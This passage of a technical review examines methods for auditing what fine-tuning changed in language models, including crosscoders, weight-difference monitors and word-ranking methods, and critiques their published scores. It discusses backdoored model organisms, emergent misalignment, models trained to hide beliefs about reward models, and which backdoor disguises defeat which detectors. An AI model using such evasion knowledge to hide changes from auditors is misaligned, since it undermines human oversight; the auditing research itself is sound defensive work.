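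A sparse dictionary applies that preference at scale. It approximates each activation $h$ as

$$h\approx b+\sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a direction, and nearly all the strengths $z_j$ are zero. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns the directions from millions of activations, by trying to rebuild each one from only a few of them. The learned directions are called features. Nobody tells the network which concepts to look for, so the features have no names at first. The feature-based method of Kempf and colleagues, mentioned earlier, relies on a dictionary of this kind.

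A crosscoder extends the idea to two models. For each piece of text, it computes one set of strengths shared by both models, but it keeps a separate direction for each feature in each model. A feature's two directions have similar lengths if it matters equally in both models, while the modified model's direction should shrink towards zero if the intervention removed the feature.

### From activations to a list of subjects

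Kassem and colleagues ran about 200 million tokens through both models and recorded the activations at the 14th layer. The text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection, or from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, depending on whether the intervention had used plain text or dialogue. For token $i$, the crosscoder reads both models' activations, $a_i^{o}$ for the original and $a_i^{m}$ for the modified model, and keeps about 100 active features. Two decoders then rebuild the activations from those features, and training minimises

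$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|a_i^{o}-\hat a_i^{o}\|_2^2+\|a_i^{m}-\hat a_i^{m}\|_2^2\Big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the hats mark rebuilt activations and the small last term brings unused features back into play. The dictionaries had around 100,000 features or more. Smaller ones gave broad features such as "statistics", where the larger ones separated out "statistical significance".

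How a crosscoder limits the number of active features matters for an audit. Older versions penalised the length of the directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this penalty can push a direction to zero in one model even though the concept is present there, making an old concept look new. When they compared the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model, most of the 3,176 features that the older method assigned only to the chat version were such artefacts. Keeping only the strongest features in each batch largely removed the problem, and MNEME does the same.

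The next step measures whether each feature grew or shrank. MNEME leaves feature $j$ out of the rebuilt activation and finds how much of it would have to go back in:

$$\beta_j^{o}=\arg\min_{\beta}\|h^{o}-\hat h_{-j}^{o}-\beta d_j^{o}\|_2^2,\qquad \beta_j^{m}=\arg\min_{\beta}\|h^{m}-\hat h_{-j}^{m}-\beta d_j^{m}\|_2^2.$$

The intervention suppressed the feature if β falls, for example from 2.0 in the original model to 0.5 in the modified model, and amplified it if β rises.

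The two models share the strengths $z_j$, so a feature that weakened has a shorter direction in the modified model. As printed, the regression fits against that shorter direction and would return nearly the same β for both models, unless the software first rescales the directions to equal length. Minder and colleagues, who introduced the measure for crosscoders, avoid this by fitting one model's direction to both models' activations and taking the ratio of the two results. In the unlearning test, Kassem and colleagues compared the lengths of the directions instead of using the regression.

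To name each feature, Llama 3.1 70B writes a short description, such as "references to divine or supernatural beings", based on the passages that activate the feature most. A language model then shortens the description to a label like "religion". For tests that use an exam, the researchers match each label to the closest exam subject.

### The published scores

Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME on three kinds of intervention and compared it with two baselines. The first decided each category by coin toss. For the second, they asked GPT-4o, a language model, to predict which categories the intervention would affect, without giving it access to either of the two models.

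| Intervention and what was scored | Audited model | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-knowledge unlearning, MMLU subjects | Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| The same | Zephyr-7B | 98% or 88% | 41% | 47% |
| The same | Llama 3 8B | 92% | 45% | 47% |
| Tuning on insecure code, MMLU-Pro subjects | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| The same, harmful behaviour | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
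| Ten examples of obedience, harmful behaviour | Llama 2 7B Chat | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary instruction tuning, harmful behaviour | Llama 2 7B Chat | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

The paper is inconsistent about these numbers, even in the version published at EMNLP, a peer-reviewed conference. For Zephyr, the number is 98% in the text but 88% in the bar chart. The introduction gives figures of up to 95% on unlearning, 85% on benign fine-tuning and 50% on emergent misalignment, none of which matches the results.

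### Unlearning: subjects found, false alarms uncounted

In the first test the researchers used RMU to unlearn hazardous knowledge from three models, until each scored about 30% on the WMDP questions. They then checked which MMLU subjects had suffered. The published version defines accuracy as

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{|\text{degraded subjects}\cap\text{flagged subjects}|}{|\text{degraded subjects}|}.$$

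This measure is usually called recall, the share of affected cases that a method finds. It doesn't penalise false alarms, so a tool that flagged all 57 subjects would score 100%. The coin toss flagged about half of them and scored 47%. The paper does not report how many subjects MNEME flagged. The number could well be high, because with a dictionary of around 100,000 features, nearly every subject has many chances to match a feature that changed.

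One of the examples may illustrate this. Religion appears among the sample features for the unlearning test, but MMLU's world religions subject is not among the ten worst-hit subjects in either of the models with published lists. That subject may have suffered a smaller loss, or MNEME may have picked up a change in the activations that did not harm the answers.

The lists themselves are useful. Zephyr's virology score fell from 53.0% to 25.9% and its computer security score from 65% to 44%, much like the damage from CUT described at the start. Llama 3 8B's worst loss was in professional medicine, from 74.6% to 25.7%. But four of the ten subjects on Zephyr's list, including jurisprudence and college physics, lost only three correct answers on tests of about a hundred questions, which could easily be chance. Kassem and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a "degraded" subject, and if drops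 this small counted, part of MNEME's score came from predicting noise.

A count of false alarms would have resolved much of this uncertainty. Without one, an auditor can treat the flagged subjects as leads and test them, for instance by generating questions that start from each subject. The experiments did not try combining the two methods.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The second test is a better challenge because the side effect has little to do with the subject of the training. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes give malicious advice or argue that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment. It appeared in about 4.7% of the evaluation answers from the Qwen model that Kassem and colleagues tuned, so an auditor who read only a few dozen answers might see one or two examples.

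They scored MNEME in two ways. The first was whether it could identify which subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had declined. Its accuracy was 92.2%, but its recall was only 63.0%, so it missed over a third of the affected subjects. Accuracy and recall are the same quantity under the paper's formula, so the 92.2% must come from the ordinary definition of accuracy, which also counts unaffected subjects correctly identified as unaffected. A tool can score well by that definition when most subjects are unaffected.

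Even on that reading, the table's rows for MNEME and the coin toss can't describe the same set of cases. MNEME's precision, the share of flagged subjects that had really declined, was 91.5%. Together with the other two figures, this implies that only about 18% of cases were affected. The coin toss has a precision of 100%, which is possible only if every case was affected. Taken by itself, a recall of 63% with a precision of 91.5% would be a respectable result, and it's the fairer summary of MNEME's performance here.

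For the second score, Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, judged whether each feature description matched a harmful prompt or answer from the misaligned model. One feature, for example, responds to "bomb" as an explosive device and could match an answer that expresses a wish to build a bomb. The researchers separately identified the features that fine-tuning had amplified and measured the overlap. MNEME scored 68.2% on both accuracy and recall, with 100% precision.

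Perfect precision sounds impressive, but it's probably an effect of how the test was built. Suppose $P$ cases are truly harmful and $N$ are harmless, and a method with recall $R$ raises no false alarms. It is right about $RP$ harmful cases and all $N$ harmless ones, so its ordinary accuracy is

$$A=\frac{RP+N}{P+N}=R+(1-R)\frac{N}{P+N}.$$

Accuracy would be higher than recall if the test included any harmless cases. Both are 68.2%, so $N$ must be zero. MNEME therefore could not have raised a false alarm, and a program that always answered "harmful" would have scored 100% on every measure.

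A defender could reply that "accuracy" here just means recall, as in the paper's formula, in which case the equality proves nothing. The coin toss is good evidence against that defence. A coin toss finds half the harmful cases, and its precision is simply the share $p$ of cases that are harmful. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is then

$$F_1=\frac{2\times p\times 0.5}{p+0.5},$$

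and this equals two-thirds only if $p=1$. The published F1 for the coin toss is between 65% and 67% in all the harmful-behaviour tests. (For insecure code, the table gives the coin toss a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.7%, but those two entries look swapped.)

### Ordinary tuning that weakens safety

The third test used two fine-tuning datasets known to make Llama 2 7B Chat comply with harmful requests. One has ten handwritten examples of an "absolutely obedient agent", none of them openly toxic. The other is Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. MNEME scored 82.2% on the first and 92.9% on the second. The F1 scores again match what 100% precision would give, so these tests have the same flaw.

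On Alpaca, GPT-4o's guess scored 94.1%, slightly better than MNEME. Kassem and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o inferred that instruction tuning can erase safety behaviour. That seems right, so the test offers no evidence that reading activations helped. The case with ten examples is more favourable to MNEME, because GPT-4o scored only 37.1%. An internal comparison is most useful when the description of an intervention gives no clue to its side effects, and the insecure-code test also fits that pattern.

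None of the three tests compared two identical models, or a pair with only a harmless difference. Features of hateful or violent text are common in any large dictionary, and some of them will probably grow a little after almost any fine-tuning. Testing a harmless intervention would have shown how often MNEME produces false alarms.

### What the public text and the dictionary leave out

In one direct comparison, Kassem and colleagues passed the real tuning data, which an outside auditor lacks, through the trained crosscoder. They compared the features that this data activated most with those MNEME had found from public text. They used a language model to score the semantic overlap, and 40% of the features scored above 90%.

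Some of the 60% mismatch may be harmless, because text can strongly activate a feature that the intervention never changed. The check is too lenient in another respect, because the crosscoder learned its features from public text. If the tuning data contained something that public text rarely mentions, the dictionary would probably have no feature for it, and the comparison couldn't reveal the gap. The researchers acknowledge that rare abilities may require extra text on the subject, but choosing that text again requires knowing where to look. The choice of text matters here, as the choice of prompt bank did for Pope and colleagues. The next section covers methods that read the weights, such as *Watch the Weights*, which don't need text similar to the tuning data.

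The dictionary also misses some of the difference between two models. Minder and colleagues measured how much by adding the chat model's features to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. Adding every feature closed 59% of the gap in predictions over full responses. Inserting only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more. The dictionary did much better on the first few words of a response, which set its tone, than on the rest. Many of its features were of little use for naming subjects, since 40% of those specific to the chat model responded mainly to the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. MNEME also examines only one layer, so it cannot detect a change confined to later ones.

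Feature names are another weak point. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a description as weak evidence if it rests only on examples that activate the feature. For moderate evidence, the description should predict which unseen passages will activate the feature and which won't. Kassem and colleagues mention scoring their descriptions but report no scores. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that an inactive feature does not mean the model has lost the information, because a more specialised feature may have taken over its role. For example, if a "virus" feature stopped activating after unlearning, the model might still know about viruses.

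A feature associated with a topic is not necessarily exclusive to it. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) found that strongly suppressing features associated with hacking reduced the model's general knowledge more than suppressing random directions did.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow changes

An ordinary crosscoder is poorly suited to small interventions. It is trained to reduce average reconstruction error, and most of that reduction comes from features that both models use all the time, such as those for grammar and common topics. A feature that fine-tuning added for one narrow subject rarely comes up in public text and barely reduces the average error, so more common features tend to take its place among the active ones.

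Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, confirmed this bias on artificial data, where they knew which concepts the models shared. Of 2,048 invented concepts, 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models, and every type of crosscoder learned those later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of them but also produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits. It is probably a good one for finding side effects too, provided the auditor then tests each lead on the models' behaviour.

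Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further and train the dictionary to predict the difference between the two models directly. Their extra loss term is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\|(a^{m}-a^{o})-(W_{m}-W_{o})\,z_\Delta\big\|_2^2,$$

where $W_o$ and $W_m$ hold the two models' versions of the directions, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the features not reserved as shared. Shared features can't absorb the difference, so the others have to explain it. To strengthen the signal, the researchers also had the original model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then ran all the resulting text through both. Even a small change in behaviour leaves traces in what the fine-tuned model writes.

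They tested this on ten model organisms with one to nine billion weights. Six had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and had become broadly misaligned. Two believed planted falsehoods, one about baking cakes and one about an abortion vote in Kansas. Another gave hints about a secret word, and the last had become fond of cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, they took the three features whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They then steered with each feature by adding its direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote.

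In all ten cases, at least one of the three features controlled the planted or misaligned behaviour. Adding the cake feature made even the original model endorse the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The effect was weakest for the fondness for cats. An earlier design with reserved shared features succeeded in six cases and ordinary crosscoders in four, although the paper lists five for one of the ordinary versions.

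Delta-Crosscoder's most relevant result for side effects came from the misaligned models, where it found a feature for harmful advice and a second one that controlled refusals. Adding the second feature made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with dangerous ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice had therefore also changed the models' internal mechanism for refusing requests, which an auditor looking only for bad advice could have missed.

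The paper reports a false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 to 60% for its rivals, but it counts a false positive when a method finds no working feature for a model, which most researchers would call a miss. A false positive usually means a flagged feature that has no effect. Delta-Crosscoder does worse by that standard, because Kassem and colleagues say that in most settings only the top feature of the three affected the behaviour. An auditor who didn't know the planted behaviour would have to work out which of the three mattered.

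They did run the control that MNEME lacked, comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and no feature stood out. On a scale where 0.5 means equal strength in both models, every non-shared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but it is the easiest possible control, since identical models have identical activations on any given text. The signal from a real change can also be small. In one run on a fine-tuned model, the most extreme feature reached only 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525. Two versions of a model with a trivial difference, such as compression, might produce values close to that.

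The ten successes also don't show that the method works without the fine-tuning data, because the training mix included that data by default whenever it was available. The researchers repeated the procedure without it in two settings, one with emergent misalignment and one with the Kansas falsehood, and recovered much the same features. But in the Kansas model, subtracting the feature suppressed the false claim only when they had included the data.

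It's also unclear how far success on these models would carry over to a commercial one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* warns that models tuned on a single narrow subject represent their training data unusually strongly and may be poor stand-ins for broader fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary text into the tuning data removed this effect. Developers often do this to protect general abilities, so the side effects of a real intervention may be much harder to find than those of the ten test models.

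## Reading the change from weights, activations and token probabilities

Three methods for finding what changed between two models are simpler than a crosscoder, which must first learn a dictionary of features from millions of activations. One compares the models' weights, another compares their average activations on arbitrary text, and the third compares the scores they give to possible next words. None of them needs test inputs related to the intervention. They are good at revealing what a developer trained a model to do, but there is much less evidence that they reveal the training's side effects.

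### The strongest directions in the weights

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the original weight matrices from the modified ones and apply singular value decomposition, which Naphade and colleagues also used. A small example shows what it does. Suppose that a layer reads two numbers and writes two numbers, and that fine-tuning changed its matrix by

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0.4\\4&-0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

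The first column is what the layer now adds to its output for each unit of the first input. It has length 5. The second column does the same for the second input, has length 0.5, and lies at right angles to the first. So the fine-tuning made one strong change and one weak one:

$$\Delta W=5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

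The strengths 5 and 0.5 are the singular values. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the right singular vectors, the input patterns that trigger each change. The columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are the left singular vectors, the directions in which the layer's output shifts in response. In a real matrix, each input pattern mixes thousands of numbers, so nobody could read it off the columns, but the decomposition has the same form.

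Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They use cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's activations line up with each direction. In the example, an activation of (1.2, 1.6) points exactly along the strong direction and scores 1, while (4, −3) scores 0. They use ordinary conversations to set a normal range of scores for each direction, and the monitor flags any later input that scores outside it.

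False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. After $n-1$ similar conversations, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in each direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

To test the monitor on unlearning, the researchers set the ranges using conversations filtered to exclude the erased material. Then they asked each model about that material.

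| Model | Erased material | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content in general | 95.42% | 0.90% |
| Harry Potter unlearning | The Harry Potter novels | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr with RMU | Hazardous biology and hacking | 36.21% | 0.74% |

The highest figure is for a model whose developers had disrupted its activations on every kind of harmful request, which is closer to safety training than to forgetting a subject. The monitor missed nearly two-thirds of the questions for Zephyr, the case most like losing knowledge of virology.

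The directions have some causal role. Removing flagged directions from Zephyr's activations as it ran raised its score on the WMDP bioweapons questions from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. This required tighter ranges, which also flagged 8.54% of ordinary conversations.

The monitor can also flag requests that activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. On average it flagged between 56% and 100% of these requests, depending on the trigger and the training method. It is much less reliable without the original model. In five models that had learned their backdoor from poisoned human feedback, it flagged at least 99% of triggered requests using the difference between the original and modified weights. Using the modified weights alone, it flagged all of them in two models and did no better than chance in another.

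Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unknown changes in three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and read those that set the highest or lowest score on some direction. For OLMo, 83 of these conversations mentioned Midjourney, an image generator, compared with 47 for Qwen and 27 for Llama. Most were requests to write image prompts. OLMo's tuning data is public, and they traced the pattern to a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations in it.

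Their other findings are less secure. They report a focus on marketing in OLMo and Llama, where the word "marketing" appears in 1.6% of the extreme conversations. But it also appears in 1.4 to 1.8% of those for the three unlearned models, so it may be common in chats that produce extreme scores. They also report that Qwen had learned Chinese political ideology, but the Chinese word for "socialism" appears in 15 of Qwen's extreme conversations, only slightly more than the 11 for OLMo and 10 for Llama.

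### Averaging activations on unrelated text

A model trained on a single subject carries a trace of it even when it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, isolate the trace by averaging. They run 10,000 web texts through both models, take the activations $h_j$ at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens, and compute

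$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{modified}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\big).$$

Differences that depend on the content of a particular text mostly cancel, which leaves the shift that all the texts share. The researchers read this shift as words with either the logit lens, which passes it straight to the model's output layer, or Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word and shows which word comes out. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". The researchers can also use the shift to steer the model. When they steered a model with a preference for cats, like the one in the Delta-Crosscoder tests, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a joke about cats.

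They tested this on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents to accept false facts as true, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six had been trained to conceal a secret word, and one was the model that favored cats. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 had to describe each model's training. A second model graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had identified the broad subject and 4 or more required specific details.

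| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Written answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage over reading answers is large, though for most of these models "something about cake baking" was enough to earn a 2.

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. Every training document concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its error by always favouring that subject. To check this, they ran both models on the training documents and replaced the modified model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original's. This made the modified model worse at predicting those documents, so its own activations along $\bar\delta$ had been helping it predict them.

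If that explanation is right, more varied training should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding only 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 web texts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 for any model. The false belief also weakened in Llama, but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. An auditor who finds no trace therefore can't conclude that the training had no effect. Broad chat tuning left little or no detectable trace, which is a serious limitation for auditing commercial models.

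### Counting the words that became likelier

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave the activations alone and compare the two models' logits. They run 1,000 web texts through both models and stop at each of the first 30 tokens, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position they note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the original and the modified model. Then they rank every token $v$ by

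$$s(v)=\text{the number of positions at which } v \text{ is among those 100}.$$

The auditor needs the full logits of both models but not their weights. The models must also divide text into the same tokens.

The method held up better than the activation method when ordinary data diluted the training. Kocher and colleagues used a small Qwen model trained on false facts about baking, mixed with anywhere from no web text to twice as much as the baking documents. At every ratio, their word list contained more relevant words than the activation method's, and the auditing agent got a higher grade with it. They argue that a faint preference for baking words can still show among very unlikely tokens when the average activation no longer reveals it.

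However, the comparison covers only one family of model organisms and uses the logit-lens version of the activation method, although Minder and colleagues had reported better results with Patchscope. The experiment is good evidence that word counts still work under dilution, but weaker evidence that they outperform the best version of the activation method.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Its developers had given it 52 false beliefs about what earns a high score from reward models, which grade answers during training, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. The top-ranked words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score better if they include chocolate, and "Kotlin", a programming language, matched one about Kotlin code. Colour words appeared only with multilingual text, because the relevant belief concerned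 answers in Spanish.

The researchers had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor without it would learn from "Kotlin" which subject to investigate, but not what the model believed. They would learn even less from "math" or "population", which also count as matches. Still, a short list of subjects is a useful start with a model trained to conceal them.

### Why the published scores do not compare

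*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains why the weight method's 95.42% can't be compared with the activation method's 91%. The first is the share of inputs that the monitor flagged at a given rate of false alarms. The second is the share of models that an agent described well enough to satisfy a grader. The models also differ, since one set had backdoors or unlearned topics and the other had narrow training with no trigger.

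The researchers therefore had each method produce a ranked list of words for the same backdoored models, all based on Qwen3.5 with four billion weights. A method's score is the position, out of 72,558, of the first word that names the hidden behaviour. The table covers a model that brings up whales when its prompt contains a secret string. The other columns show results for the same backdoor disguised in different ways.

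| Method | Plain backdoor | Whale words penalised without the trigger | Hidden units shuffled | Only input-reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if later layers would pass it on unchanged. The J++-lens, an existing technique, estimates how those layers transform it. With that correction, a target word was among the top ten words read from the weight difference in 11 of the 12 settings in the main comparison, which excluded the last two disguises.

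An auditor with full access should run at least one method that reads ordinary text and one that reads the weights, because the first kind failed when training had removed every trace of whales from ordinary text, and the second failed when the disguise was in the weights. These results come from one small model and one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few places mean little.

### Large internal changes with little visible effect

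The shuffled model behaves exactly like the plain backdoor, yet its weight difference is mostly noise. The 2×2 case shows why. Suppose that a layer's matrix is the first one below, and that someone swaps its two input units along with everything that feeds them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}\ \rightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-3&3\\-3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

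Each column still receives its own signal, so the output is identical for every input. But the weight difference has a singular value of 6, larger than the 5 in the earlier example. An auditor who measured damage by the size of the weight change would rate this harmless swap as more damaging than the earlier example.

Logits can mislead in the same way. A rise of 6.9 in a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 1,000. If that takes the token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, Diff Mining may rank it first even though users will almost never see it. The plain whale backdoor came close to this case, since the model mentioned whales on 0% of prompts without the trigger.

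The size of an activation change doesn't reveal its cause either. Zhong and Raghunathan flagged prompts on which the activations had moved unusually far. In one backdoored model, this method flagged 72% of harmful requests without the backdoor trigger but only 12% of those with it, because ordinary safety training had moved the activations further than the backdoor had. An auditor can use this kind of measurement to detect that something changed inside the model, but still has to measure the model's behaviour.

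### Signs of damage elsewhere

Nearly all the results above concern the intended change, whether an erased topic, a planted fact or a hidden trigger, and a few concern side effects.

The clearest examples of side effects come from the unlearned models that Zhong and Raghunathan audited. One of the extreme conversations for Zephyr contained a news article about an outbreak of West Nile virus, and the model answered with gibberish. The Circuit Breaker model also answered with gibberish when asked in Ukrainian how to improve cyber hygiene. Neither text is hazardous, so both failures look like side effects. But Zhong and Raghunathan present the conversations as examples of unlearned content and don't count how many were harmless.

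Another possible lead is the keyword "cooking", which appears in 79 of Zephyr's extreme conversations and 76 of Circuit Breaker's, but in only 18 to 43 of each public model's. The difference may come from the smaller sample that the researchers used for unlearned models, and they warn against comparing the numbers directly. An auditor looking for side effects would at least ask both versions of Zephyr some questions about cooking.

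The overfitting experiment measured this side effect directly. When Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along $\bar\delta$ on ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models predicted the text better, so the bias towards the training subject had slightly worsened their predictions on unrelated text. The test was inconclusive for Gemma, because replacing activations along almost any direction made its predictions worse.

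Their agent also found some side effects of training on bad advice. It reported that the model trained on risky financial advice also recommended extreme options on questions outside finance, and the grader gave this description full marks. The agent could question both models, so the finding doesn't rest on the activations alone.

Diff Mining also found an untargeted change. When Kocher and colleagues mixed web text into the baking documents, pornographic and vulgar words often rose in the ranking. They suspect that earlier tuning had suppressed these words and that further training on raw web text brought them back. If so, a developer who mixed in ordinary data to protect general abilities would have weakened an earlier safeguard. The researchers did not test whether the model had become more likely to write pornographic or vulgar text.

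In most of these cases, the side effect was something that training added or spread. For this reason, Diff Mining would probably work well on the ten factual edits that Pope and colleagues audited. The edited model kept mentioning Albania and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, and a method that counts which words become more likely on unrelated text should find those names quickly. Nearly the same words would describe both the intended edits and their side effect.

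Lost knowledge is much harder to find this way. Like adversarial decoding, Diff Mining finds only what became more likely, though an auditor could easily reverse it to find what became less likely. The bigger difficulty is that lost knowledge of virology shows up mainly in text about viruses. If one web text in 1,000 is about viruses, a change confined to those texts could affect at most 0.1% of positions, whereas in the 70-billion-weight Llama even the fiftieth word on the list had become more likely at about 7% of positions. Averaging activations over all the texts would dilute the change just as much. The weight method doesn't average over text, but like that of Naphade and colleagues, it can miss minor changes.

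The tests also made the target easier to find. In the backdoored models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, the planted behaviour made up 20 to 50% of the training examples. The researchers expect that in a large, legitimate fine-tune, the top directions would mostly describe the legitimate part. A side effect would probably be even harder to find, because it usually has no training examples of its own.

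A word list also doesn't show which way a behaviour changed. One of the tested models was backdoored to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Its control was trained on the same prompts but always refused. The J++-lens, applied to the weight difference, ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. An auditor could tell from either list that the fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not whether it had weakened the safeguard or just trained the model to keep refusing.

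### From the target to a search for damage

Knowing the target is still very useful, because *RippleBench* and similar tests need a subject to start from. Suppose Zephyr's developer had said only that it "improved safety". Among the model's extreme conversations, 30 mention "virus" and 31 "covid", compared with seven to nine for each word in the public models. This difference would be enough to suggest starting with viruses. Questions about neighbouring subjects could then reveal the lost virology knowledge, even if the auditor had not thought to test it.

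If the developer has stated a purpose, the auditor can also check the word list against it. In a baking model, for example, vulgar words need an explanation.

An auditor can also use the target to choose the text. Kocher and colleagues suggest a dedicated collection when the auditor already suspects a subject, and their example of colour words shows how much this can matter. For Zephyr, the auditor could run introductory biology texts through both models and rank the words whose logits fell. The loss would then affect many positions instead of one in 1,000. This small extension of the published method is untested.

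With white-box access, the auditor can test whether the loss of a neighbouring ability has the same internal cause as the intended loss. Zhong and Raghunathan restored much of Zephyr's hazardous biology knowledge by removing a few directions, but for MMLU they report only the average, which stayed near 57%. A separate virology score would have been more informative. If virology had also recovered, the same directions were probably suppressing both. If not, the virology knowledge might be gone or suppressed by other directions.

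Each lead then needs a behavioural test. Pope and colleagues' pipeline would suit this, with prompts about the suspected subject added to its general banks. But a search that starts from the target can only test for side effects that the target suggests. An auditor who learned that a model had trained on insecure code would test its programming, and perhaps its knowledge of security, long before asking it whether AI should enslave humans. To find side effects that the target doesn't suggest, the auditor still needs broad prompts unrelated to it.

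## Training a model to report how it changed

An auditor with a list of suspicious words or internal features still has to work out what they mean. Asking the modified model how it changed would be simpler, but models are poor at describing what fine-tuning did to them. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to describe these changes, using a small add-on that converts traces of the fine-tuning into a written answer.

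The add-on is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights fixed. Where a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, the adapter adds a second product, $BAx$. The matrix $A$ reduces the input to a few numbers (often 16), and $B$ expands them to the size of the layer's output. Many developers also fine-tune with LoRA, so an auditor can often treat a fine-tuned model as the original plus one adapter, and attach a second one to it.

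### One adapter for many models

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model. Each had a favourite topic, such as American basketball, that came up only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of these versions to name the topic, and tested it on the other 100. For Qwen3-4B, a judge model gave the answers an average of 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the same adapter scored 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, and an adapter trained on news stories did just as badly on the favourite topics. When the researchers trained an adapter to report the secret codes, it got none of 100 right.

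Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model and more varied training. They made nearly 700 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, covering eight kinds of behaviour. One version mentioned tidal pools in every conversation, another added errors when asked to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks. The researchers then trained a single introspection adapter $A$ to minimise

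$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\mathbb{E}_{(M_i,x,y)}\big[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the fine-tuning that planted behaviour $i$, and $M_i$ is the resulting model. The symbol ⊕ means attaching an adapter, $x$ is a question such as whether the model behaves oddly on certain kinds of request, and $y$ is the correct description. The questions are much the same for every model, so the adapter can give the right answer only by using $\Delta_i$.

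The researchers added a second stage of training to reduce invented answers. They held back a tenth of the models, had the adapter produce reports on them, and scored each report for accuracy. They then trained the adapter to produce accurate reports rather than inaccurate ones.

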